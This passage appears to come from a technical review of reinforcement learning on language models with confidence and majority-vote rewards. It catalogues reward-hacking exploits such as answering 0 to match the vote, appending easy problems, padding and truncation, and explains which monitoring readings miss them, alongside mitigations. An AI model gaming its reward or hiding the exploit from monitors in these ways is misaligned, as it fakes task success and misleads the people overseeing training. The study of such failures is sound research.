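Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its outputs. After 846 steps, the model still reasoned coherently but gave 0 as its final answer. In one output, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both ended with 0 and earned full reward because all the other outputs also ended with 0. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had used an answer of 0 as a hypothetical example of how a model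 could exploit majority voting.

### Whether confidence rewards would produce them

Majority voting depends only on the final answer, while a confidence reward covers every token. If the answer takes up four tokens of a 300-token solution, raising the log-probability of each from −0.1 to 0 would increase the solution's average log-probability by only about 0.001. A confidence reward therefore gives a model little incentive to keep its reasoning and change only the answer, as the science model did.

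An averaged reward would also discourage the kind of output that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Two random words with a log-probability of −8 each, followed by five nearly certain tokens at −0.01 each, average −2.3, far below the honest solution's −0.28. But their total is about −16, higher than the honest solution's −84, so a reward based on total log-probability would favour the nonsense.

Without the random words, a stock answer would score well under either formula. Five tokens at −0.01 each give an average of −0.01 and a total of −0.05. A confidence reward could therefore sustain a stock answer once the policy is nearly certain of it. Reaching that certainty is harder, because the answer has to become predictable after many different questions.

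The closest observed case is the 1.5B model that Zhao and colleagues trained on negated token entropy. It ended up repeating one character whatever the prompt, so its output ignored the question but contained no answer. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on self-certainty, and performance collapsed in every setting, but they don't describe the models giving a stock answer.

A model can also give a stock response before any reward has affected it. On the truck problem, Qwen2.5-3B initially returned the prompt's blank code template, including the placeholder comment. It did the same after 10 and 20 steps of training on self-certainty, and attempted a real program only at step 30. On another programming problem, the model trained with correct mathematical answers also returned the blank template. Neither run had trained on programming, so the rewards didn't teach the model this response.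 Attributing a stock answer to a reward therefore requires outputs from both before and after training.

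## Why a frozen scorer is exploited sooner than an updated one

In an experiment that compared two scorers, Zhao and colleagues saw a policy learn to append a second problem. They trained a model on self-certainty twice. In one run, a frozen copy of the base model computed the rewards. In the other, the policy scored its own outputs with its current probabilities, so the scorer changed at every update.

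### The comparison

Both runs used 224 outputs per update, a quarter of the usual 896. Around the 100th update, the policy trained with the frozen scorer began writing another problem and its solution after its answer. Its outputs suddenly became much longer and its validation accuracy collapsed. The run with the updated scorer stayed stable.

If each problem had the usual seven outputs, 100 updates of this size cover 3,200 problems, less than half of the MATH training set. The exploit therefore came early in terms of data but fairly late in terms of updates. The main Intuitor run on MATH lasted only 58 updates, and if this comparison had stopped there, the frozen scorer might have looked as safe as the updated one.

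The first version of the paper, from May 2025, claims in the heading above this experiment that online self-certainty (self-certainty measured with an updated scorer) "prevents" reward exploitation, and adds that policies trained this way "show no signs of reward hacking". Its closing discussion is more careful, noting that training with a frozen scorer got worse over time and suggesting that larger runs will need periodic updates to the scorer or a mixture of the two approaches. A later version has an appendix on failures with an updated scorer, including the 7B model that deteriorated at a high learning rate. It calls self-certainty "a weaker learning signal", because outputs with high self-certainty are not guaranteed to be correct.

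"Prevents" is too strong for this evidence. Zhao and colleagues report a single comparison, with one reward and no mention of repeat runs. If the base model appended a problem once in 10,000 outputs, the first 100 updates would include about two such outputs on average. In about one run in nine they would include none, so GRPO would have no appended problem to reinforce. Two runs could therefore differ this way by chance, because they sampled different outputs.

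Frozen scorers don't always fail quickly. The writing model that Wang, Hou and colleagues trained against a fixed scorer still beat its starting point on most measures after 1,000 updates, though this may be because every group included a reference text.

### Why a fixed score is vulnerable

Zhao and colleagues present their result as a case of over-optimisation, citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). That paper studies reward models, networks trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. Because these predictions are imperfect, a policy trained for long enough against a fixed reward model can learn to produce outputs that the model overrates. The reward then keeps rising while quality falls.

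When the reward is confidence, the argument is that a frozen scorer keeps the same weaknesses. Training moves the policy towards outputs for which nobody has checked that confidence indicates correctness. An updated scorer changes along with the policy, so a trick that raises the reward at one stage may stop working later.

A frozen scorer's weak points don't change during training, so a small bias can build up over many updates. Suppose the scorer gives a 300-token solution an average self-certainty of 20, and gives a 200-token easy problem appended to it an average of 24. The whole output then averages 21.6, which is 1.6 more than the solution alone. That gain is the same at the first update and the thousandth, so whenever the policy samples such an output, GRPO pushes the policy in the same direction. The fixed score doesn't explain where the bias comes from, though, because an answer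 key is also fixed and does no harm if its answers are right.

The bias comes from relying on a link between confidence and correctness that holds only for ordinary outputs. Kang and colleagues measured this link on samples from a model that hadn't been trained to raise its confidence. If one output in 10,000 contains a second problem, such outputs barely affect the measurement, even if they all score far too high. GRPO can make these outputs common, and the measured link then barely applies to what the policy writes.

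This differs from the usual account of learned reward models, which tend to misjudge text unlike their training data. Appended problems aren't unusual text for a base model, and Qwen2.5-7B was already writing them before training. The frozen scorer accurately measures how predictable the text is, but predictability is no longer a sign of a correct answer.

All of this also applies to an updated scorer at the start of training, when the two scorers are the same network. They give any particular output the same score, so appending a problem raises the reward by the same amount in both runs. Any real difference between the runs must come from how the updated scorer changes afterwards.

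### Why updating might remove the payoff

It isn't obvious why updating the scorer would delay exploitation. When GRPO reinforces an output, it raises the probability of that output's tokens, which usually makes the policy more confident when it writes the same text again. A policy that starts appending problems should therefore become more confident in them, and an updated scorer would reward them more. Zhao and colleagues say that the updated reward "co-evolves with the policy", but they don't explain why it doesn't increasingly favor the exploit.

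One possible explanation is that the policy becomes more confident in its ordinary solutions first. Appending text raises the reward only if the added text scores higher than the solution it follows, so the gain shrinks if the solution's score rises toward that of the added text. The table continues the example, again with invented scores.

| Scorer | Solution | Appended problem | Whole output | Gain from appending |
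|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, at any stage | 20 | 24 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| Updated, more confident in solutions only | 23 | 24 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Updated, equally more confident in both | 23 | 27 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Updated, much more confident in appended problems | 23 | 30 | 25.8 | 2.8 |

If appended problems are rare, nearly all the training text is ordinary solutions. The policy becomes more confident in those, and most of the gain from appending may disappear before GRPO has reinforced appending much. If appended problems are common from the start, the policy also becomes more confident in them, and the gain can persist or grow.

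This would fit what happened to Qwen2.5-7B, which already tended to append problems and did so more over time, even though the scorer was updated. The comparison of scorers probably used Qwen2.5-3B, the paper's default model. Its prompt included an instruction to stop right after the boxed answer, which should have made appended problems rare. If this explanation is right, an updated scorer protects against a shortcut the policy seldom takes, but not against one it already takes often.

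This explanation has gaps. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so the solution's score need not catch up. GRPO also rescales scores within each group, so a gain of 0.4 can matter as much as one of 1.6 if the other outputs score almost the same. A direct test would take the frozen run's outputs with appended problems and score them with the updated run's policy from the same stage of training. If appending a problem still raised the score as much as before, the explanation would be wrong, and luck would seem more likely.

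A scorer that updates with the policy offers little protection from a shortcut that the policy can learn in a few updates. Two consecutive versions of the policy differ by one small update and will rank the same outputs almost identically, so the scorer's movement only matters over many updates. The looser argument, that a policy can't learn to exploit a moving target, is therefore hard to believe over short periods.

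### Raising the score without changing the text

Updating the scorer also creates a weakness that freezing avoids, because the policy can now earn more for the same text. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes output $y$, and let $u_\theta(y)$ be the score that the same network gives it. The change in the parameters that raises the average reward fastest is

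$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,u_\theta(y)=\underbrace{\sum_y u_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{write different outputs}}+\underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta u_\theta(y)}_{\text{score the same outputs higher}}$$

With a frozen scorer, the score doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the right-hand term is zero and the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

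GRPO leaves out the right-hand term even when the scorer is updated, because it treats each score as a fixed number when computing the update. Maximising self-certainty directly, without GRPO, restores the term, which may be why accuracy eventually collapsed when Zhao and colleagues tried it. But the direct method also dropped GRPO's comparison of outputs within a group, so their run doesn't isolate the term's effect.

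Under GRPO, the confidence scores the policy gives its own text still change as a side effect of training. In the earlier example with a four-token vocabulary, raising the probability of the most likely token from 0.70 to 0.97 raises self-certainty from 0.43 to 2.08. The policy may still write the same token as before, in which case a frozen scorer would keep giving it 0.43.

Comparing outputs within each group cancels part of this inflation. All the outputs in a group begin from the same prompt, so greater certainty about the first word raises all of their scores. If the outputs are equally long, their scores rise by the same amount and their advantages don't change. Extra certainty can change the ranking when it applies at points that only some outputs reach. This is true of every point in the text of an appended problem, so the inflation could still favour outputs that include one.

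Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, froze their scorer because of this weakness. They trained Qwen3-8B to mark students' exam answers step by step. After each step, they insert the words that introduce the final mark and read off the probability of each possible mark. The probability-weighted average gives the mark the model currently expects to award. Their reward is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{|m-m^*|}{M}\Big)-\frac{\gamma}{MT}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\!\big(0,\,|\hat m_k-m^*|-\beta\big)$$

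where $m$ is the mark awarded, $m^*$ the correct mark, $M$ the maximum, and $\hat m_k$ the expected mark after step $k$ of $T$. The left part rewards a final mark close to the correct one. The right part is a penalty, with weight $\gamma$, for expecting a mark more than $\beta$ away from the correct one along the way. Because it uses correct marks, this isn't a confidence reward, but the penalty does depend on a model's internal probabilities.

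If the policy supplied those probabilities itself, training could reduce the penalty by changing them without changing the marking. For example, on a question worth four marks, an expected mark that stays near 2 until the last step is never wrong by more than about two marks. Wu and colleagues therefore take the probabilities from a copy of the model made before reinforcement learning began.

Adding the penalty raised agreement with examiners on biology questions that the model hadn't seen in training. The gain averaged 0.021 over three pairs of runs, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But this doesn't show that freezing was necessary, since Wu and colleagues don't report a run with an updated scorer. They found that the trained policy's probabilities for the marks stayed close to the frozen copy's, with an average KL divergence of 0.026, and they take this as evidence that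 the frozen readings remained valid. The small divergence also means that an updated scorer would have given nearly the same readings on those outputs.

Another safeguard was to keep the penalty's weight low enough that it couldn't push a correct output below an incorrect one in the same group. This limits how much the policy could gain from manipulating the penalty, whether or not the scorer is frozen.

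### Whether confidence still indicated correctness

To check the updated scorer, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the trained policy was still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They collected self-certainty scores for answers to MATH500 from two policies, one trained on self-certainty and one trained with correct answers. For each policy, they used the Mann–Whitney U test to see whether correct answers tended to rank higher when all of that policy's scores were ranked together. Both policies had become more confident overall, and the one trained on self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

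This is good evidence that training didn't simply raise the policy's confidence in everything until right and wrong answers looked the same, since the test would then have found little difference between them. But it doesn't show that updating the scorer prevented this, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the same test for the policy trained with the frozen scorer.

The test also compares answers to different problems, while GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Suppose a policy is always right on easy problems, with scores around 25, and always wrong on hard ones, with scores around 20. The test would find that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but among answers to the same problem, the scores would contain no information about which to reinforce. In their benchmark evaluations, Zhao and colleagues had each model write its most likely answer to each problem.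 If they did the same here, the test didn't compare any two answers to the same problem.

Longer runs with updated scorers have gone less well. Jin and colleagues found that the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped more after 105 steps. Accuracy eventually fell in their self-certainty run, as it did in the *No Free Lunch* runs and in He and colleagues' run. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, saw the same rise and collapse in their self-certainty baseline. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the English part of the competition problems that He and colleagues used. Its MATH500 score went from 71.2% before training to 68.4% at the end, while training with correct answers raised it to 83.6%.

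An updated scorer therefore doesn't prevent failure. The frozen scorer failed sooner in the one matched pair of runs, but that finding doesn't extend to step counts from different papers. In *No Free Lunch*, accuracy under an updated scorer was already falling by step 40, while the frozen scorer in the Intuitor experiment failed at the 100th update. The models and settings differed, so this doesn't reverse the matched result, but it does mean that 100 updates can't be considered early in general.

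The failures can also differ between frozen and updated scorers. Zhao and colleagues identified a particular trick that exploited the frozen scorer, whereas other researchers using updated scorers have mostly reported shorter reasoning, repetition or growing confidence in wrong answers. Updating may therefore delay one exploit without preventing others.

### Scorers that follow the policy slowly

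The periodic updates that Zhao and colleagues suggest would combine the two approaches by keeping the scorer fixed for a while and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the policy. The interval would matter a great deal. If an exploit takes 100 updates to emerge, copying the policy every 20 updates could shrink the exploit's reward several times before then. Copying it every 200 updates would be too late, because the new scorer would already have learned to append problems.

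A moving average is a smoother alternative. At each adjustment, the scorer's parameters become a blend of their old values and the policy's:

$$\text{scorer}\leftarrow\alpha\cdot\text{scorer}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{policy}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the scorer frozen, and an $\alpha$ of 0 replaces it with the policy.

*NOVER* (2025) makes this adjustment every 100 steps with $\alpha=0.9$. After 1,000 steps, the starting model still makes up 35% of the blend. The method needs a reference answer for each question. The policy writes its reasoning, and the scorer measures how predictable the reference answer is after that reasoning. The reward goes to the outputs in a group that make the answer most predictable.

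With only a frozen scorer and a format check, this training failed in two ways. Some outputs became extremely long and garbled. In others, the policy almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the subject. Adjusting the scorer helped a lot, but output length still occasionally increased sharply. Training became fully stable only with two further changes: a bonus for reasoning that was both shorter and more useful than that of other outputs, and a rule that gave no reward to outputs in the wrong format. These results support the view that a frozen scorer becomes outdated. But the test didn't include a scorer that matched the policy at every step, so it doesn't show whether slow updating is better than full updating.

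Another option is to decide which experiences may change the scorer. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tried this with agents in simple grid worlds and simulated robots in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then rates both copies with the agent's current scorer, before the experience can change it. The agent keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

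In one of Opryshko and colleagues' tasks, an agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives five points, which encourages the agent to push the box down. An ordinary agent learns to use the tile repeatedly, while the new method rejects the experiences that lead there. Across seven tasks, with ten runs each, the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true objective. It needs some initial data free of exploits to teach the evaluator what the task normally looks like. They compared the method with agents that had stopped learning altogether, which differ from agents that keep learning against a frozen evaluator.

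Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared all three schedules in language models, though with majority voting instead of confidence. In their method, a teacher model answers each problem eight times, and the policy earns a reward for matching the teacher's most common answer. The teacher is a moving average of the policy, with $\alpha$ rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. If training lasted 300 updates, the starting model would still make up about 22% of the teacher at the end. They also tested a frozen teacher and ordinary majority voting, where the policy's current outputs decide the answer. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

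| Model and training problems | Frozen teacher | Moving-average teacher | Policy's own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.5 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 39.3 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 58.5 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 36.9 | 39.0 | 35.0 |

The moving average did best in all four settings. The frozen teacher matched the policy's own vote in one setting and did slightly better in the other three. So freezing was, if anything, better than full updating here, which is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found with self-certainty.

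The two results are compatible, because predictable text gets no extra reward from a vote. The main danger with voting is that the policy's outputs come to agree on a wrong answer. In an example Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give from the run with the policy's own vote, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 109 + 33 = 142, then gave its final answer as 0. A frozen teacher can't drift towards 0 along with the policy, but it repeats its own mistakes throughout training, which may be why a slowly improving teacher did better.

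With a confidence reward, a frozen scorer still rewards predictable text. The moving average worked with voted answers, but that is therefore only weak evidence that it would stop a policy from appending problems to raise its self-certainty.

Even for voting, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the teacher, because the teacher is also the reference model for the KL penalty. Updating the teacher to follow the policy loosens that penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the policy more freedom to change.

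## Detecting and limiting the exploits

The reward alone won't show that a policy has started to exploit it, whichever scorer is used. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems for 300 updates, about six passes, using Intuitor's settings. They rewarded self-certainty in one run, negated token entropy in another and average log-probability in a third. In all three, accuracy rose sharply during the first pass and later collapsed, soonest with token entropy and last with self-certainty. Average self-certainty stayed high while accuracy collapsed, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was succeeding.

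The policy trained on self-certainty learned to append unrelated questions to its answers, while the other two policies repeated themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with a small model, appended problems appeared only when the scorer was frozen. Here the policy scored its own outputs, so the scorer changed during training, but the exploit still appeared in a longer run.

Ghimire and colleagues also tracked the correlation between average reward and accuracy over a sliding window of updates. The correlation averaged near zero for all three rewards. Noise may partly explain this, because each update uses different problems, but a rising reward was still not a useful sign of whether accuracy was rising or falling.

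### Which readings move

The table shows how each exploit should change seven readings. The columns for loops, truncation and appended problems are based mainly on observed runs, while the column for easier restatements is inferred.

| Reading | Verbatim loop | Boilerplate | Truncation | Appended problem | Easier restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Output length | Up, often to the limit | Up | Down | Up, sometimes suddenly | Usually down |
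| Repetition ratio | Up sharply | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Density of reasoning words | Down | Down | Down | Either way | Either way |
| Token entropy | Near zero | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Final answers per output | None, or many copies | One | One | Two or more | One |
| Accuracy on labelled problems | Down | Little change at first | Little change, then down | Depends on which answer the grader reads | Down |

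Tracking output length does not detect a policy that replaces reasoning with an equal amount of filler. In the earlier worked example, the complete solution had 300 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.28, and the cut version had 200 tokens. Adding 100 filler tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.01, restores the original length and raises the average to −0.13. Something similar may have happened in the programming run that Jin and colleagues rewarded with token entropy, where outputs were only 11% longer at the end than at the start.

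The repetition ratio doesn't detect boilerplate or appended problems, because both use new sentences. Counting final answers is an easy way to detect an appended problem, but it misses the other exploits unless they also affect the answer box. Entropy falls in every column, but it also falls in a healthy run with a confidence reward, so a drop alone doesn't indicate an exploit. Reasoning words can disappear while accuracy is still improving, as they did in Qwen2.5-3B.

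Accuracy on a small labelled set is the most direct check, but the set has to resemble the training problems. After six passes of Intuitor training, the accuracy of Ghimire and colleagues' 3B model fell from 69% to 1% on GSM8K, but its LiveCodeBench score fell only from 0.135 to 0.129, so a test of programming alone would have missed the collapse. A set of 200 problems would reveal a collapse but not the start of a slow decline, because chance alone moves the measured score by about 3.5 points (one standard error) when the true accuracy is 60%.

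Another possible check is whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues used this separation as evidence that Intuitor was robust, and Ghimire and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MATH500. Ghimire and colleagues' published figures are consistent with each other if the effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would then mean that the score doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

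| Model | Score tested | Effect size | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | Self-certainty | 0.44 | 0.578 |
| After Intuitor, six passes | Self-certainty | 0.59 | 0.124 |
| After PRISM, six passes | Self-certainty | 0.77 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | Separate reward model | 0.89 | 0.578 |

The base model was slightly less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The collapsed Intuitor model's confidence separated the two better, although it solved only 12% of the problems. Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can therefore miss an exploit that has ruined a model's accuracy.

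### Changing how length counts

Dividing total log-probability by length discourages brevity but encourages padding. Dividing by a different power of the length doesn't solve the problem in the worked example, because no single power prevents both cutting and padding. The padded version scores below the complete solution only when the power is below about 0.05, and the cut version does so only when it is above about 1.96. Dividing by the square root of the length, for instance, gives the complete solution −4.85, the cut version −2.69, the padded version −3.55 and the version with an appended problem −4.20, so all three shortcuts still score higher than the complete solution.

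A length penalty has a similar problem. Suppose training subtracts 0.0005 per token from average log-probability. The scores then become:

| Output | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | −0.280 | −0.430 |
| Cut short | −0.190 | −0.290 |
| Padded | −0.145 | −0.445 |
| Easy problem appended | −0.188 | −0.438 |

The penalty is just large enough that padding and appending no longer raise the reward, but it widens the truncated version's lead over the complete solution from 0.09 to 0.14. A penalty that applies only above a certain length would avoid this, though it would still allow padding up to that length and wouldn't stop truncation.

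Repetition penalties target verbatim loops. They don't stop a model from appending a problem, and they can penalize legitimate algebra or code that has to repeat an expression. The triviality correction described earlier is better suited to templated prose. Nobody seems to have tested a plain repetition penalty alongside a confidence reward.

### Stopping at the first final answer

Ending an output at its first boxed answer, or scoring only the text up to that point, should prevent a model from raising its reward by adding another problem or padding after the answer. It might also remove a useful check that the model would have made after boxing its answer.

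Using a program to stop the model is more effective than instructing it to stop. In the frozen-scorer run, the model appended problems even though its prompt probably included an instruction to stop.

Even with an enforced stop, the policy can put an easy problem before the set one. This raises the average just as much as putting it afterwards, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the policy boxes the easy answer, the program stops there and the set problem is never attempted. In the worked example, that output would have an average of −0.05, better than any version that includes the complete solution.

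The policy could also omit the box and keep writing. Giving outputs without a box a score of zero wouldn't discourage this under rewards based on token entropy or log-probability, because zero is the highest score either can reach. Those outputs would need a score below those of the other outputs in the group.

### The KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty with four strengths of KL penalty.

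| Strength | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.598 | 0.081 | 0.390 |
| 0.0001 | 0.793 | 0.616 | 0.090 | 0.364 |
| 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |
| 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.618 | 0.130 | 0.394 |

The strength of the penalty made little difference in mathematics, which the model was trained on. It mattered most for writing programs, where the best score was nearly double the worst. Without a penalty, or with the weakest one, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model on LiveCodeBench. The exact best strength is uncertain because each row appears to be a single run and CRUXEval-O scores don't improve steadily as the penalty gets stronger.

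The main Intuitor results match the 0.005 row exactly, which suggests that the default strength was 0.005, the value given in the paper's text, rather than the 0.0005 in its table of settings.

These runs probably ended too early to test whether the penalty prevents exploitation. Jin and colleagues tested this more directly on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by comparing their default runs, which had no penalty, with runs that used a penalty strength of 0.005.

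| Reward | Final accuracy and length, no penalty | Final accuracy and length, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 13.9%, about 8,100 tokens | 12.7%, about 1,040 tokens |
| Average log-probability | 13.9%, about 8,000 tokens | 14.2%, about 1,170 tokens |
| Probability disparity | 13.3%, about 8,180 tokens | 14.1%, about 1,170 tokens |

The penalty replaced outputs near the length limit with very short ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. If outputs first shrink and later grow, as suggested earlier, the penalty may only have slowed the same process. At step 80, the penalised run with self-certainty had 13.0% accuracy and outputs of about 1,460 tokens, so its outputs were also losing their reasoning. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the penalty again slowed the decline but did not improve the result much.

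The KL penalty does little to discourage appending a problem. Suppose the starting model appends a problem to 1 in 10,000 outputs, and the policy learns to do so every time, writing the added text just as the starting model would. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 10,000, or 9.2, and at a strength of 0.005 the penalty is 0.046. In the invented scores used for the frozen scorer, appending a problem raised self-certainty by 1.6. GRPO rescales the scores, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable in training, but a penalty strong enough to outweigh the gain would probably also restrict useful changes.

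### Slower updates, larger groups and early stopping

A lower learning rate stabilised Intuitor on Qwen2.5-7B, as described earlier. By contrast, when Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch instead of one, final accuracy with token entropy as the reward fell to 8.3%. The same change raised the final score from 15.4% to 17.7% when the reward came from tests, although that run also used a different clipping limit. Faster learning therefore isn't necessarily harmful, but it moves the policy more quickly towards whatever behaviour is rewarded.

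The evidence conflicts on group size, the number of outputs sampled per problem. Zhao and colleagues got better mathematics scores with 14 outputs per problem than with seven. Jin and colleagues found that outputs shortened faster with larger groups when self-certainty was the reward. With eight outputs per problem, outputs were still about 3,000 tokens long after 80 steps, whereas with 16 they were below 1,000 tokens by step 90.

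Both effects could be real. A larger group gives a less noisy comparison, which helps while confidence still favours better answers. But it also contains more extreme outputs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the most confident output lies on average about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean in a group of seven, and about 1.77 in a group of 16. Once the most confident outputs are exploits, larger groups reinforce them more strongly. The 58-update Intuitor runs may have ended before this had a noticeable effect.

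Stopping training early avoids the later damage, but the right time to stop depends on the model and the goal. After 10 updates, Intuitor had raised Qwen2.5-3B to 0.811 on GSM8K and 0.618 on MATH500, slightly above its scores after 58. But the 1.5B model scored 0.152 on GSM8K after 10 updates and eventually reached 0.711. Programming scores also kept improving after mathematics scores had levelled off. A labelled set is therefore the natural way to choose a checkpoint. The experiments with resumed GRPO showed that stopping early also leaves a better starting point for training with tests.

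He et al. found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. This doesn't seem to hold for every confidence reward, since accuracy still fell when Jin et al. trained on just 279 programming problems with self-certainty as the reward. He et al. also propose using the number of steps before collapse to measure how much a model stands to gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. A short training run with a confidence reward is therefore useful for comparing models, even if nobody keeps the trained model.

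### Adding correct answers

Combining the confidence reward with a reward for matching an answer key discourages the policy from sacrificing correctness. Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from self-certainty and from correct answers. The combination scored 0.632 on MATH500, compared with 0.612 for self-certainty alone and 0.636 for correct answers alone, so adding confidence to the correctness reward brought no benefit.

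Using the two signals in sequence worked better. One pass with self-certainty followed by one with correct answers reached an accuracy of 0.672, compared with 0.644 for two passes with correct answers. The difference is 14 problems out of 500 in a single comparison, so the result is promising but could be due to chance.

In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined the signals for Qwen2.5-7B while limiting the influence of confidence. Their initial experiments showed that a certainty reward was prone to hacking, so they normalised certainty within each group of 16 outputs. They subtracted the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation, and then rescaled the results so that the least certain output scored 0 and the most certain scored 1.

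Normalising certainty matters because Li, Yuan and colleagues multiply it by 0.05 and add it to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A confident wrong answer can then score at most 0.05, while any correct answer scores at least 1. If certainty were the only reward, normalising it would change nothing, because GRPO already rescales the scores within each group.

The protection disappears when every output in a group is right, or every output is wrong. All the differences in reward then come from certainty, and GRPO's rescaling makes even small differences count as much as large ones. In a group of correct answers, rewarding certainty could favour the answer with the most predictable padding.

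The full method is meant to reward certainty on problems the policy usually solves and penalise it on problems the policy usually fails. The printed formulas appear to do the reverse, and it isn't clear which version was run. The method averaged 46.9% across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with about 45.9% for rewarding correct answers alone. A variant that always rewarded certainty gave the shortest outputs and averaged 45.4%. It didn't collapse, but it was no better than leaving certainty out of the reward. The paper doesn't report a run without the normalisation, so the normalisation's contribution is unknown.

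They also found that the policy was writing Python code in its solutions, which they treated as another way of gaming the answer checker, so they gave any solution with executable code a reward of zero. Normalising certainty couldn't have fixed this, because the problem involved a different part of the reward.

### Adding a process reward model

PRISM, the method that Ghimire and colleagues propose, uses another language model as the outside signal. A process reward model judges the steps of a solution as well as its conclusion, so it doesn't need the correct answer to each training problem. They used GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before judging. For each solution, it gives every paragraph a score and also scores the solution as a whole. If $m$ is the lowest paragraph score and $c$ the overall score, the process reward is

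$$\frac{2mc}{m+c}$$

This is low whenever either part is low. A solution with an overall score of 0.9 but one paragraph at 0.1 gets only 0.18. PRISM calculates separate advantages for this reward and for self-certainty, then combines them:

$$\hat A=\gamma\,\hat A_{\text{self-certainty}}+\hat A_{\text{process}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of self-certainty. All the trained models below are final checkpoints after six passes. The 3B model trained on MATH and the 7B model on DAPO-17k.

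| Model and benchmark | Before training | Correct answers | Intuitor | Process reward only | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 0.686 | 0.846 | 0.011 | 0.746 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 0.578 | 0.672 | 0.124 | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva-Math | 0.096 | 0.257 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.571 | 0.679 | 0.466 | 0.514 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.614 | 0.720 | 0.698 | 0.580 | 0.732 |
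| Qwen2.5-7B, Minerva-Math | 0.121 | 0.342 | 0.368 | 0.202 | 0.379 |

PRISM was stable over 300 updates, and its outputs stayed concise. The paper reports an average improvement of 34% over Intuitor, which is a difference in percentage points. Most of this comes from the 3B model, where the average gap is 54 points because Intuitor had collapsed. On the 7B model, the gap is 14 points, nearly all from GSM8K.

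An Intuitor run that stopped early is a fairer comparison. After a single pass, Zhao and colleagues' 3B model had gained 12 points on GSM8K and seven on MATH500, while PRISM gained 14 and six points, respectively. The starting scores differ slightly between the two papers, but on these benchmarks PRISM seems to have done more to preserve the early gain over a long run than to increase it.

The process reward also failed when used alone. Accuracy rose and then dropped suddenly, while the process reward kept rising. The 3B policy had stopped putting its answers in boxes, so the grader marked them wrong. Counting boxed answers would have caught this failure, which monitoring length would have missed because output length stayed stable. Self-certainty encouraged the policy to keep using the box, which may be why combining the two signals worked better than using either alone.

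PRISM does not guard against errors that GenPRM misses, and the policy could learn to write flawed solutions that GenPRM scores highly. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Running a 7B model on every output also takes much more compute than reading probabilities that the policy has already computed. Another outside check has a model verify its own solutions on tasks where checking is easier than solving. With this check, He and colleagues report sustained improvement, but they call the evidence preliminary.

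### When one correction feeds another bias

Several of these remedies removed one problem and exposed another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this pattern in learned reward models, which score outputs according to human preferences. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They tested each penalty strength with four random seeds.

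| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

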